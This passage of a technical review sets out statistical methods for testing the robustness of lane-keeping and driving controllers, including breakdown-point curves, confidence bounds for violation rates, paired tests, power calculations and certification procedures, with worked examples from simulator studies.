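For the invented test, the result is β = 4.3 and x₅₀ = 2.08. Standard software reports these values without warning that the test stopped at level 2. Suppose the tester adds ten episodes each at levels 2.5 and 3. The original data are consistent with violations in 8 and 10 of these episodes, respectively, which would put the breakdown point at 2.10, but also with violations in only 4 and 5, which would move it to 2.75.

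The lower end of the curve is even less reliable. The original fit predicts one violation in about 7,000 episodes at level 0, but the test ran only ten episodes at that level.

### When the rate never reaches one half

Toxicologists have the same problem when their highest dose kills fewer than half the animals. In *Dose–response toxicity and locomotor effects of Mucuna pruriens-based phytotherapeutic combinations*, a study of fruit flies, the highest concentration of a plant extract, 2.0%, killed 45.6% of the flies. A logistic curve put the concentration that would kill half of them at 2.058%, and a probit curve, which is also S-shaped, put it at 2.061%. The study calls both figures extrapolations and recommends testing higher concentrations. The two curves have nearly the same shape around the middle, so their estimates would agree even if both were wrong.

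*Comparative evaluation of green-synthesized CeO2-rich and multi-rare-earth-containing oxide-rich nanoparticles* follows a stricter rule, reporting "not reached" with no estimate or interval if the response stays below 50% at every concentration. *International Network for Comparison of HIV Neutralization Assays* records such a result as greater than the highest concentration tested.

Reporting the breakdown point as "greater than 2" would overstate the result of the invented test. If the true chance of a violation at level 2 were exactly one half, a set of ten episodes would have four or fewer with a violation 38% of the time. The tester should report that the test did not locate the breakdown point and that 4 of 10 episodes at level 2, the highest level, included a violation.

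### When outcomes flip between two levels

The opposite problem arises when the disturbance level separates the outcomes perfectly. Suppose all ten episodes at level 1.5 are clean and all ten at level 2 include a violation. A steeper curve then always fits better, so β grows without limit, and any breakdown point between 1.5 and 2 fits equally well. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* recounts Albert and Anderson's proof that a finite best fit exists only if the outcomes cannot be separated in this way. *Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod* reports that separation is more likely in small samples and describes a remedy called Firth's method. This method adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite, but the estimated steepness then depends heavily on the penalty.

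A simpler solution is to report the two levels as a bracket, stating that the breakdown point lies between 1.5 and 2. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) do this for driving agents in CARLA in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, and they also report a bracket when a fit doesn't converge. If outcomes are mixed and the fit converges, they report the curve's midpoint with a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs within each level and refitting the curve to measure how much the midpoint varies. If the observed rate never crosses one half, they report no breakdown point.

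*Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* reports brackets of this kind. Lee multiplied a network's estimates of lateral offset and heading by noise, and a conventional controller steered the car using the noisy estimates. The car drove two tracks in the racing simulator TORCS at 20 m/s, in a lane 4 m wide. At each friction setting, Lee raised the noise until the car left its lane. The table gives the last noise level at which the car finished the lap and the first at which it failed.

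| Road friction | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8–2.0% | 2.2–2.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.8–2.0% | 1.8–2.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.5–1.8% | 1.8–2.0% |

The design shows only that this combination of network and controller went from finishing a lap to failing somewhere between 1.5% and 2.3% noise. With one result per setting, the design can't show how often the car would fail at 1.8% noise. The brackets are not confidence intervals, and a lucky lap could move one of them up by one noise level.

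The difference between the tracks is even weaker evidence. Track A has a longer lap (6.2 km, against 3.9 km for the other track), which gives the car more chances to leave the lane, and its bends are slightly sharper. These differences could also explain why the car failed earlier there, which Lee suggests was due to poorer image quality. At a friction of 0.9, the brackets for the two tracks are identical. The friction settings also don't translate directly to real roads, because the sharpest bends, like those in Lee's numerical simulations, require at least twice the grip that ordinary tyres provide.

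### Curves that do not rise steadily from zero

A controller may leave the lane now and then even without any disturbance, for example at one difficult bend. Forcing an ordinary logistic curve through such data makes it too shallow. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eye tests, uses a curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(−β · (x − α)))

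In a lane test, γ would be the violation rate without disturbance, and λ the share of episodes that have no violation however strong the disturbance. The midpoint α is then no longer the breakdown point. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the chance of a violation is 55% at α and reaches one half at a slightly weaker disturbance, α − 0.22/β. If λ is above one half, the chance of a violation never reaches one half. This could happen if only gusts from the left push the car out of its lane and most episodes have gusts from the right.

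Performance can also improve as the nominal disturbance level rises. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered recorded camera images at five severities and measured how much a network's steering changed. The steering error grew steadily with severity for 32 of 42 kinds of alteration. Among the others, it barely changed for some, peaked at a middle severity for two, and was higher at low severities than at high ones for one, an overlay of detected edges.

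They then tested a real car, starting at the highest severity and trying a lower one only after a failure. This order saves expensive drives and, if harm grows with severity, narrows down where the car starts to fail. With the edge overlay, the car passed at the highest severity, so they never tested the lower severities, where the recorded data showed larger errors.

Severity grades are a design choice. In *PerturbationDrive* (2026), three people set the top grade for the same family of image alterations. They strengthened each alteration until a human could no longer tell from the image how to drive, set the maximum just below that point, and divided the range into five equal steps. If a controller fails at grade 3 in both fog and blur, the two images were therefore about equally far from confusing a person, but the disturbances were not necessarily equally common or physically similar.

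The HIV comparison's rule is to give no value if the observed rate crosses one half more than once. In that case, the result of a lane test is the plotted rates with their counts. A dip in the middle may be luck or a fault in the simulation, so the tester can look for the cause in the individual episodes.

A breakdown point also depends on everything else that varies in the test. *ROBOGATE* (2026) estimated where a robot arm's success rate falls through 50% as several properties of its task change. The estimate was 0.49 for friction, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.55, and 0.42 kg for the object's mass, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.75 kg. *ROBOGATE* attributes the wide interval for mass to interactions between mass and other properties. Varying speed and grip at random during a sweep of side wind would make the breakdown point less certain in the same way. Holding speed and grip fixed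 would give a more precise estimate, but only for that speed and grip.

### How the choice of levels can decide a ranking

An average over all disturbance levels depends on how many severe levels the tester included. The following invented rates show how this choice can reverse a comparison of two controllers.

| Disturbance level | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 6% |
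| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 45% |

A test that stops at level 1.5 gives an average of 3% for A and 10% for B, so A looks much safer. A test that continues to level 2.5 gives 28% for A and 19% for B, so B looks safer. If the tester then adds levels 1.75 and 2.25 to locate A's breakdown point more precisely, A's average gets worse again, although neither controller has changed.

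Comparing breakdown points avoids this problem but ignores how often each disturbance level occurs. By this measure B is more robust, with a breakdown point above 2.5 compared with about 1.9 for A. But suppose the six levels make up 70, 20, 8, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1% of real driving, so that 98% happens at levels 0 to 1. The weighted violation rate is then 0.6% for A and 5.2% for B, so A leaves its lane far less often. The weighted rate is the right measure of everyday safety, provided that the weights come from measurements. The full curves are still useful because they show that A needs protection from rare, strong disturbances.

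*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) similarly found that rankings of image classifiers at a single disturbance size depend heavily on the size chosen, and it recommended comparing whole curves.

The curve can plot a measure other than violations. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) raise the noise in steps of 0.01 and plot the value that a network's squared error stays below with 95% probability. A lane tester could plot the clearance that 95% of episodes stay above. In the invented test, such a curve could show clearance shrinking between levels 0 and 1, where the violation rate stays at zero.

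### When the curve shows a cost

A curve of another quantity is harder to interpret if that quantity combines several things. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested networks trained by constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a form of reinforcement learning meant to raise the reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. A second version, SRPL-CPO, also received a prediction of how many steps remained before the next safety violation. Both drove in simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, with 500 scenarios at each level of Gaussian noise added to their lidar distances.

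The plain version's cost rose from about 2 without noise to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while the cost of SRPL-CPO stayed below 3 at every level. The lidar distances are scaled so that 1 means 50 m, so a noise level of 0.01 is a standard deviation of half a metre.

The cost is 2 for each time step with a collision and 2 for each step off the road. An average of 10 therefore means about five bad steps per scenario. Like the share of time in violation, this average mixes how many drives went wrong with how long they stayed that way. Even without noise, cost and violation counts disagree about these networks:

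| Without noise | CPO | SRPL-CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| Scenarios with the car off the road | 16% | 21% |
| Scenarios completed | 88% | 82% |

SRPL-CPO had the lower cost but left the road in more scenarios and completed fewer. The noise experiment is good evidence that the added prediction made this training method's cost much less sensitive to independent lidar noise, since the gap is large and 500 scenarios per level is a fair number. The experiment does not show that fewer drives included a violation, and a cost curve has no breakdown point in the sense used here. Plotting the share of scenarios with any cost would have shown how many drives included a violation and provided a breakdown point. Keswani and Bhattacharyya note that they tested only Gaussian noise, so the result may not hold for rain or a misaligned sensor.

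### Attempting and succeeding

At some disturbance levels the right response is to stop, so a single curve mixes up the ability to judge whether to go with the ability to get through. To separate the two, Bulat and colleagues tested seven driving agents in CARLA on seven families of scenarios. Most families change one measured quantity in small steps, such as the width of a gap between obstacles or the time between oncoming cars, while one changes the type of roadside object. For each agent they plot commitment, the share of runs in which it attempts the passage, and competence, the share in which it gets through without contact. If commitment is higher than competence, the agent is attempting passages that it can't complete.

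In one family, two parked cars leave a gap that is set to twelve widths, from 3.64 m down to zero. The agent's car is 1.84 m wide. Bulat and colleagues count a gap as blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 m, which allows for mirrors and a small margin. Each agent drove each width three times, so each had 12 runs on the four blocked widths.

| Agent | Runs in which it stopped | Runs with contact | Mean driving score |
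|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| TF++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |

(In its other three runs, PlanT 2.0 squeezed through the widest blocked gap, 2.07 m, without contact.)

SimLingo hit the parked cars every time and got the highest driving score. An agent that pushes through can gain more points from the extra distance it drives than it loses for the collision. But BridgeDrive also hit the cars in every run, once pushing a parked car 55 m, and it scored lowest. The driving score therefore can't be used to tell whether an agent stops.

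TFv6's commitment and competence curves both cross one half at a gap width of about 2.8 m, so it mostly attempts gaps that it can pass. It is also rather cautious, refusing 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. SimLingo attempts every width but passes cleanly only from 3.38 m upwards.

These breakdown points depend on the scenario as much as on the agent. When barriers and a vending machine formed the gap instead of parked cars, SimLingo passed cleanly through gaps down to 2.44 m, the narrowest of any agent. Some curves weren't S-shaped. With a vending machine and two bins at the roadside, TFv6 refused more than half of its runs, including some where nothing stood in its lane, and it passed cleanly in every run only when the objects reached farthest into the lane. In left turns across oncoming traffic, TFv6 collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones. In one family of left-turn scenarios, its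 competence boundary was 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds.

Bulat and colleagues also report decision accuracy, a summary number that averages the share of passable cases where the agent passes cleanly and the share of impassable cases where it stops. An agent that always stops scores 0.5. The expert scored 0.74 and TFv6 0.60, while BridgeDrive scored 0.26 despite having the fourth-highest driving score.

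This summary can mislead too. Further training raised a warehouse robot's decision accuracy from 0.34 to 0.50. The retrained robot passed through every passable gap cleanly, but it no longer stopped at any blocked gap. In one family, it went from stopping in all 15 blocked runs to hitting something in all 15.

The difference between twelve stops out of twelve and none out of twelve is clear, and the design supports it well for this scenario. The design doesn't support ranking agents whose intervals overlap, because there are three runs per width and outcomes in CARLA vary even when the settings stay the same. The labels also depend on the chosen margins. When Bulat and colleagues varied these margins, the best and worst agents kept their places, while those in the middle changed order.

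If the car can slow down or stop, a lane-keeping test needs the same two curves, one for the share of episodes in which the car kept driving and one for the share in which it finished without a violation. The joint failure rule described earlier counts a stopped car as a failure. This is right at mild disturbance levels, but in a bend too slippery for any controller at the set speed, stopping is the best outcome available.

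### Changes that do not add up

Some disturbances have no scale. A test that switches from day to night, with nothing measured in between, can show a drop in performance but no breakdown point. Mallak and Maalouf tested camera-based networks in VISTA under such changes. They ran 100 episodes per configuration, each with at most 200 steps at 30 steps per second, and compared each network's success with its success under its training conditions.

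| Change from the training conditions | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.0% |

If the effects of scene and time of day added up, changing both would produce a drop of about 62%. The measured drop was smaller than the drop from changing either one alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes some edges easier to see at night.

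The averages cover several networks, so the results of a single network are a better check. One network used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model, and was trained only on rural summer days. Its success rate was 92.1% on rural roads at night, 60.6% on urban roads by day and 84.8% on urban roads at night. Adding the separate losses from night and urban driving would predict about 53% for urban roads at night, so a forecast based on testing one change at a time would have been badly wrong, in this case too pessimistic.

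The evidence that changes in season and time of day worsen each other's effects is less direct. The closest single changes in the paper are day to night, at 31%, and summer to spring, at 15%. The seasonal change runs in the opposite direction, so its figure comes from a network with different training data. Direction makes a large difference in these results. The figure for night to day is 67%, more than twice that for day to night.

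Averaging success by the number of changes can also mislead, because each number covers different environments. The BLIP-2 network's average success was 89% with one change, 88% with two and 90% with three. Its two worst environments were both urban, dry and in daylight, and no environment with three changes combined those conditions. Without those two environments, the averages fall from 96% to 92% to 90%. The choice of environments hid this decline, just as the choice of levels decided the comparison between controllers A and B.

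The networks drove the same routes with the same random seeds, so the results can be used to compare them and to identify the changes that harmed them most. The sizes of the drops don't apply to longer drives, because an episode lasts at most 6.7 seconds. If 31% of such episodes ended early and the risk stayed constant, about 96% of one-minute episodes would end early.

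## What a small number of episodes can and cannot show

In the invented test, the controller drove ten episodes at each of levels 0, 0.5 and 1 and never left its lane. Tests this small are common. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) note that robotics researchers often judge a learned controller on fewer than 50 runs. Many papers don't report the number of runs. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) could find the number of trials behind the success rates in only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands.

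The calculations below treat each episode as an independent trial with the same unknown chance p of a violation. This requires new random starting states and disturbances for every episode. If the episodes are related, they provide less information and the uncertainty is larger than calculated.

### The bound after zero violations

The chance that n episodes all finish without a violation is (1 − p)^n. With ten episodes and p at 50%, this is about 0.1%, so a clean test practically rules out such a high rate. With p at 10% it is 35%, so a clean test would be no surprise. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test has only a small chance δ of happening:

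(1 − p)^n = δ, and therefore p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

At 95% confidence (1 − δ, with δ = 0.05), ten clean episodes give an upper bound on the violation rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty ten-episode tests would be clean. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 26%, because that probability would also depend on what the tester knew about the controller beforehand.

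The bound 1 − δ^(1/n) equals 1 − exp(ln δ / n), which is close to −ln δ / n when n is large. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper bound after n clean episodes is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The rule gives 3% for 100 episodes, where the exact bound is 2.95%, and 30% for ten episodes, where the exact bound is 26%. The rule is cautious because it slightly overstates the bound.

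In these formulas n counts episodes, not time steps, because the car's position at one step almost fixes its position at the next. Applying the rule of three to the 6,000 states recorded in ten clean episodes would wrongly treat them as independent trials and give a bound of 0.05%. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial.

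Pooling episodes from neighbouring levels can tighten the bound a little. The three levels with no violations have 30 episodes in total, which puts their average violation rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence. If the rate at level 0 is no higher than at the other two, the bound also holds for level 0. That is usually a fair assumption, although performance can occasionally improve as the nominal disturbance grows.

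### Intervals for other counts

When some episodes include a violation, the Clopper–Pearson interval applies the same reasoning to give both a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. For k violations in n episodes, the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer violations is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the chance of k or more is 2.5%.

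| Violations in ten episodes | Clopper–Pearson interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% | 0 to 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 to 45% | −9 to 29% |
| 4 | 12 to 74% | 10 to 70% |

With zero violations the upper end is 31% instead of 26% because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for an error on that side.

The last column uses the formula in most textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. It gives a reasonable result for four violations but fails near zero. Because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, it gives an interval from 0 to 0 when there are no violations. If the true rate is 5%, about 60% of ten-episode tests have no violations, and their intervals all miss the true rate. An interval labelled 95% would then contain the true rate only about 40% of the time. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, reject the formula for safety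 certificates for this reason.

Symmetric error margins can also mislead at high success rates. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot controllers, runs ten episodes per task and gives the uncertainty as about ±30 percentage points near 50% success and ±19 near 90%. At 90%, that margin would extend to an impossible 109%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for nine successes in ten runs from 55.5% to 99.7%, extending much further below 90% than above it. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes per task for claims about a single task, and that advice holds with either formula.

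The Clopper–Pearson interval captures the true value at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it is wider than necessary. Vincent and colleagues use a tighter bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before the calculation, so the same data can give different answers. For ten episodes without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 21% with a random number of 0.5, but other random numbers would give anything from zero to 26%. One draw in twenty gives exactly zero. The method achieves its stated coverage over many tests, but the Clopper–Pearson interval is easier to defend in a single safety report.

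### Whether the violation rate rose at all

Level 0 had no violations in ten episodes and level 2 had four. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the disturbance made no difference. In that case, the four violations would fall at random among the 20 episodes, and the chance of all four landing in the same group of ten would be 2 × 210/4,845, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. The usual convention requires a p-value below 0.05, so the difference isn't established. With a fifth violation at level 2, the p-value would have been 0.03.

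Barnard's test, another standard choice, does not treat the total number of violations as fixed, and it gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the same data. When two standard tests give p-values on opposite sides of the significance threshold, the evidence is borderline, and the tester should have chosen the test before seeing the results.

A better analysis uses the whole sweep. Five of the 50 episodes included a violation, one at level 1.5 and four at level 2, so the levels of these five episodes add up to 9.5. There are 2,118,760 ways to pick five episodes out of 50, and only 2,352 of them have a total at least that high. If the level made no difference, a pattern this strong would occur about once in 900 tests. The invented test is therefore good evidence that violations become more frequent as the disturbance grows, but it provides very little information about how frequent they are at any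 one level.

### How many clean episodes a limit requires

Solving the bound for n gives the number of violation-free episodes needed to show that the violation rate is below a chosen limit.

| Limit on violations per episode | Episodes at 90% confidence | Episodes at 95% confidence | Driving time at 95%, one-minute episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 29 minutes |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 1 hour |
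| 1% | 230 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 50 hours |

A single violation raises the numbers in the 95% column to 46, 93, 473 and about 4,740. Even the strictest limit, 0.1% per one-minute episode, is lenient for a car, because at 20 m/s it allows one violation every 1,200 km.

These are minimum numbers of episodes, and a good controller can easily fail a test that allows no violations. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about 0.035%. A tester who expects an occasional violation should plan more episodes and state in advance how many violations the test allows. Vincent and colleagues advise fixing both the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting states beforehand, because running until the results look good breaks the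 assumptions behind the interval, unless the design allows for early stopping.

### Crash rates from 125 runs

A lane-keeping comparison with more than ten times as many runs per condition shows what a larger sample can establish. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) tested small networks that steer from camera images in VISTA. In the electrical networks, each connection between artificial neurons has a fixed strength, while in the chemical networks its strength depends on the signal. Some networks connect every neuron to every other, and others use the sparse four-layer design of the 19-neuron controller described at the start.

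Each type of network drove 125 runs per condition, in summer and winter scenes. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Without added noise, and with Gaussian image noise of variance 0.1, four of the five types never crashed. Doubling the variance to 0.2 gave these crash rates:

| Network | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, sparse, 19 neurons | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Chemical, fully connected, 19 neurons | 0.18 | 0.02 |
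| Electrical, sparse, 19 neurons | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Electrical, sparse, 64 neurons | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Electrical, fully connected, 64 neurons | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Zero crashes in 125 runs is consistent with a true crash rate of up to 2.9% (the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval), or about one crash in 34 runs. Farsang and colleagues contrast these crash-free results with the fully connected electrical network, which crashed in 2% of winter runs even without noise. That is two or three runs out of 125, and Fisher's test against zero crashes gives a p-value between 0.25 and 0.5, so this difference could easily be chance. With noise of variance 0.1, there was a clear difference: the same network crashed in 9% of summer runs, while the others still had no crashes.

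At the higher noise level, the two chemical networks have summer rates of 0.11 and 0.18, with intervals of about 0.06 to 0.18 and 0.11 to 0.26. Fisher's test comparing the two gives a p-value of 0.15 to 0.2, depending on how the published rates were rounded. The worst network's rate of 0.68 has an interval of 0.59 to 0.76, far above both. The comparison therefore reliably identifies the worst network but doesn't rank the two chemical ones.

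Farsang and colleagues conclude that sparse wiring works better with both kinds of synapse and that chemical synapses make the networks more robust. The crash rates clearly support the first conclusion only for the electrical networks. The evidence for the second is mixed. With 19 neurons and the same sparse wiring, the chemical network crashed less often than the electrical one, with p-values of about 0.08 in summer and 0.01 in winter. But the 64-neuron sparse electrical network, which has almost the same number of adjustable values as the chemical one (1,828 against 1,833), crashed half as often as the chemical network in summer, though with a p-value of about 0.1 that difference isn't clear either. Their case for robustness also draws on the smoothness of the driving and on which parts of the image influenced the steering. In a follow-up, *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for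 Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) cite the earlier work as having shown that chemical synapses are more robust than electrical ones, which is a more general claim than the crash rates alone can justify.

All of these intervals assume independent runs, and the paper gives too little detail to confirm that. It reports prediction errors for five trained networks of each type, so the 125 runs could be 25 drives by each of five networks, but it doesn't specify how the runs were divided among networks, routes or starting positions. If many runs shared a network or a stretch of road, the correct intervals are wider.

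More runs also can't extend a result to conditions that the test left out. *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (2022) ran 21 networks 200 times in each of five conditions. None of the networks crashed in summer or winter, the seasons in their training data, which puts each network's crash rate in each of those seasons below about 1.8%. In conditions absent from training, crash rates reached 32% in fall, 36% in spring and 67% at night. The only network with no crashes in fall still crashed in 29% of its spring runs. A confidence interval from the summer test applies only to the episodes that test could have drawn, which did not include night driving.

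### Power and paired comparisons

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Suppose one controller has a true violation rate of 10% and another 40%, and each drives ten episodes. Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 in only about 15% of such comparisons, so it would usually miss this fourfold difference.

For two rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of episodes that each controller needs for 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

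n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 356 episodes per controller, the figure in *Physical AI*. Swapping success and failure doesn't change the result, so distinguishing violation rates of 40% and 30% also takes 356 episodes per controller. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, so good controllers are the hardest to compare.

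Giving both controllers the same starting states and disturbances reduces the number of episodes needed to compare them, because it removes the variation that comes from some episodes being harder than others. In the earlier example of 100 shared episodes, only A had a violation in 15 and only B in 5. McNemar's test uses only these 20 episodes. If the controllers were equally safe, each of these episodes would be as likely to go against A as against B, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would have a probability of about 0.04. Treating the same results as two unrelated groups, with 40 violations in 100 episodes for A and 30 in 100 for B, gives a p-value of about 0.18.

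With the same pattern of agreement, 155 shared episodes would give 80% power, compared with 356 separate episodes for each controller. The saving depends on how often the outcomes agree, so a test report should give all four paired counts. Readers can't run McNemar's test from the two violation totals alone.

A difference that isn't statistically significant isn't evidence that two controllers are equally safe. For the summer crash rates of 0.11 and 0.18, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the fully connected network crashing about 2 percentage points less often to about 16 points more often. To claim that a network that needs less computation is no less safe, a developer has to state in advance the largest acceptable increase in crash rate and show that the whole interval stays below it.

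### Many levels and the best result

In a disturbance sweep, testers can compare controllers separately at every level. If two controllers are equally safe and the tester applies a 5% threshold at each of nine levels, the chance of at least one false difference can reach 37%. Reporting only the level with the clearest difference would then present a chance result as a real difference. Results with no violations can also occur by chance. If a controller has a true violation rate of 10% at each of five levels and drives ten episodes per level, it has an 88% chance of completing at least one level without a violation.

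The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so with five levels each p-value must be below 0.01 instead of 0.05. Holm's method gives the same overall protection but finds more real differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. If five levels gave p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.5, Bonferroni would count only the first as significant, while Holm would count the first two. Mallak and Maalouf combined Holm's method with paired tests on matched seeds and routes in their VISTA experiments, which suits a comparison of many networks under many changes.

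Upper bounds need the same correction if they have to hold at all levels at once. For 95% confidence across five levels, each level's bound needs 99% confidence. Ten clean episodes then give a bound of 37% instead of 26%, and showing a rate below 10% takes 44 clean episodes per level instead of 29. No correction is needed if the tester chooses one main level before the test and draws the conclusion from that level alone.

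### The CORE-RL certificates

In October 2026, GS and colleagues combined most of these steps into a three-part procedure for deciding whether to accept a controller from an outside supplier. The tester can send observations to the controller and receive its commands but can't look inside it.

1. An episode fails if the controller misses its goal or if its safety cost, added up over the episode, exceeds a budget (a joint failure rule).
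2. The tester runs 10,000 episodes at each point of a noise grid, drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. The grid crosses three levels of noise in the observations with three levels of noise in the commands, giving nine settings.
3. For each setting, the tester computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate, with a Bonferroni correction so that all nine bounds hold together at 90% confidence. A setting passes if its bound is at most 5%.

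GS and colleagues applied the procedure to three tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. The tasks involve a walking robot, a car and a simple point-like robot, and none is lane keeping. For each task, the team tested one network from each of four training methods. Without noise, only 2 of the 12 networks passed.

The best car network narrowly failed to earn the certificate. It missed its goal in 1.64% of episodes and broke the safety budget in 3.00%, and it would have passed on either criterion alone. It failed in one or both of these ways in 4.60% of episodes, with an upper bound of 5.10%. Without the correction for nine settings, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the network would have passed.

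The correction is needed for a claim about the whole grid but not for a claim about driving without noise, so a tester has to choose between those claims beforehand. Missing the certificate also doesn't show that the true rate is above 5%. The observed rate was below that limit, and about 16,000 episodes with the same share of failures would have been enough to pass.

For the point-like robot, the best network tolerated noise in its commands but not in its observations. Its failure rate was 2.9% without noise and 3.0% at the highest level of Gaussian command noise, and both settings passed. With Gaussian observation noise of 0.05, the rate rose to 39%, an increase too large to attribute to chance with 10,000 episodes per setting.

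The noise and attack scales probably measure different things. An attack should do more harm than random noise of a similar size, yet the same network passed all nine settings of a deliberate attack with nominal sizes of up to 0.06, failing in about 3% of episodes. The certificates also apply only to individual networks, since each training method supplied only one network.

GS and colleagues calculate that 45 failure-free episodes are enough to certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence. With one failure the number rises to 77, with ten to 306 and with 100 to 2,275. The observed rate with 100 failures is 4.4%, so most of the episodes are needed to distinguish a rate just below the limit from one just above it. The 45 episodes cover a single setting, and certifying a nine-point grid with the Bonferroni correction takes 88 failure-free episodes at each point, or 792 in all. This is far fewer than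 the 90,000 episodes that GS and colleagues ran for each network and type of noise, so the procedure is practical for a controller with a very low failure rate.

### When a small test is enough

Small tests are often defended on the grounds that they only need to demonstrate an idea. That defence is sound when the claim is that something can happen. One recorded violation at level 1.5 proves that the controller can leave its lane under that disturbance in that simulator. One successful drive through a gust proves that the car can be kept in its lane in that gust. If controller A leaves the lane and controller B stays inside under exactly the same disturbance, B can handle at least one case that A can't.

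A few episodes can't reliably show how often something happens. "Safe", "robust" and "fewer violations" all describe rates, and so does "works under side wind" if the reader is meant to expect the next drive to succeed. In the paired example, only A left the lane in 15 episodes, and only B left it in five. Using one of the 15 as a demonstration would be truthful but would leave out the five in which B did worse. The ten successful runs by Moyalan and colleagues can't support a violation rate for windy roads, partly because there were only ten and partly because the forces weren't a random sample of wind.

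A single violation disproves the claim that a controller never leaves its lane, but no number of clean episodes can prove it, because they only lower the upper bound on its violation rate.

Small tests can support a claim about violation rates when the effect is very large. If one controller leaves its lane in all five of its episodes and another in none of five, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.008. That is good evidence that the second controller is safer in those conditions. However, its violation rate is still uncertain, since five clean episodes are consistent with a rate as high as 52%.

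The case for running only a few episodes is stronger for physical robots, where each run takes time and equipment, than for simulated lane keeping. Tatari's network trained on about two hours of simulated driving. Showing a violation rate below 5% takes 59 one-minute episodes without a violation, which is about half as much driving as the training. Camera-based simulators are slower, but *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* reports 200 runs per condition for each of 21 networks, so a few hundred episodes are feasible there too. A developer who runs only ten can still publish the idea, as long as the report states the count and claims only what ten episodes can show.

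## Repeated runs, training seeds and other reasons episodes are not independent

A few hundred simulated episodes give the narrow intervals of the previous section only if the episodes are independent. Episodes that share a road, a gust pattern or a trained network tend to end the same way, so each additional one adds less information than an independent one would.

### Time steps and repeated routes

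The overlap is greatest between neighbouring time steps of a single drive. Let φ be the correlation between the lateral errors at neighbouring steps, and suppose it fades by the same factor with every further step. For estimating the average lateral error, n steps are then worth about

n · (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent measurements. With φ = 0.95, the 600 steps of a 60-second episode are worth about 15. Recording ten times as often gives 6,000 steps, but neighbouring steps are then more alike, and the result is still 15. Violations cluster in the same way. The 54 violating steps at level 2 of the invented test belong to only four excursions.

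Repeating a route has a similar effect. If the route includes a bend that the controller handles badly, new sensor noise in each run changes exactly where the car runs wide, but most runs will still include a violation. A hundred such runs provide little evidence about the violation rate on a route without that bend.

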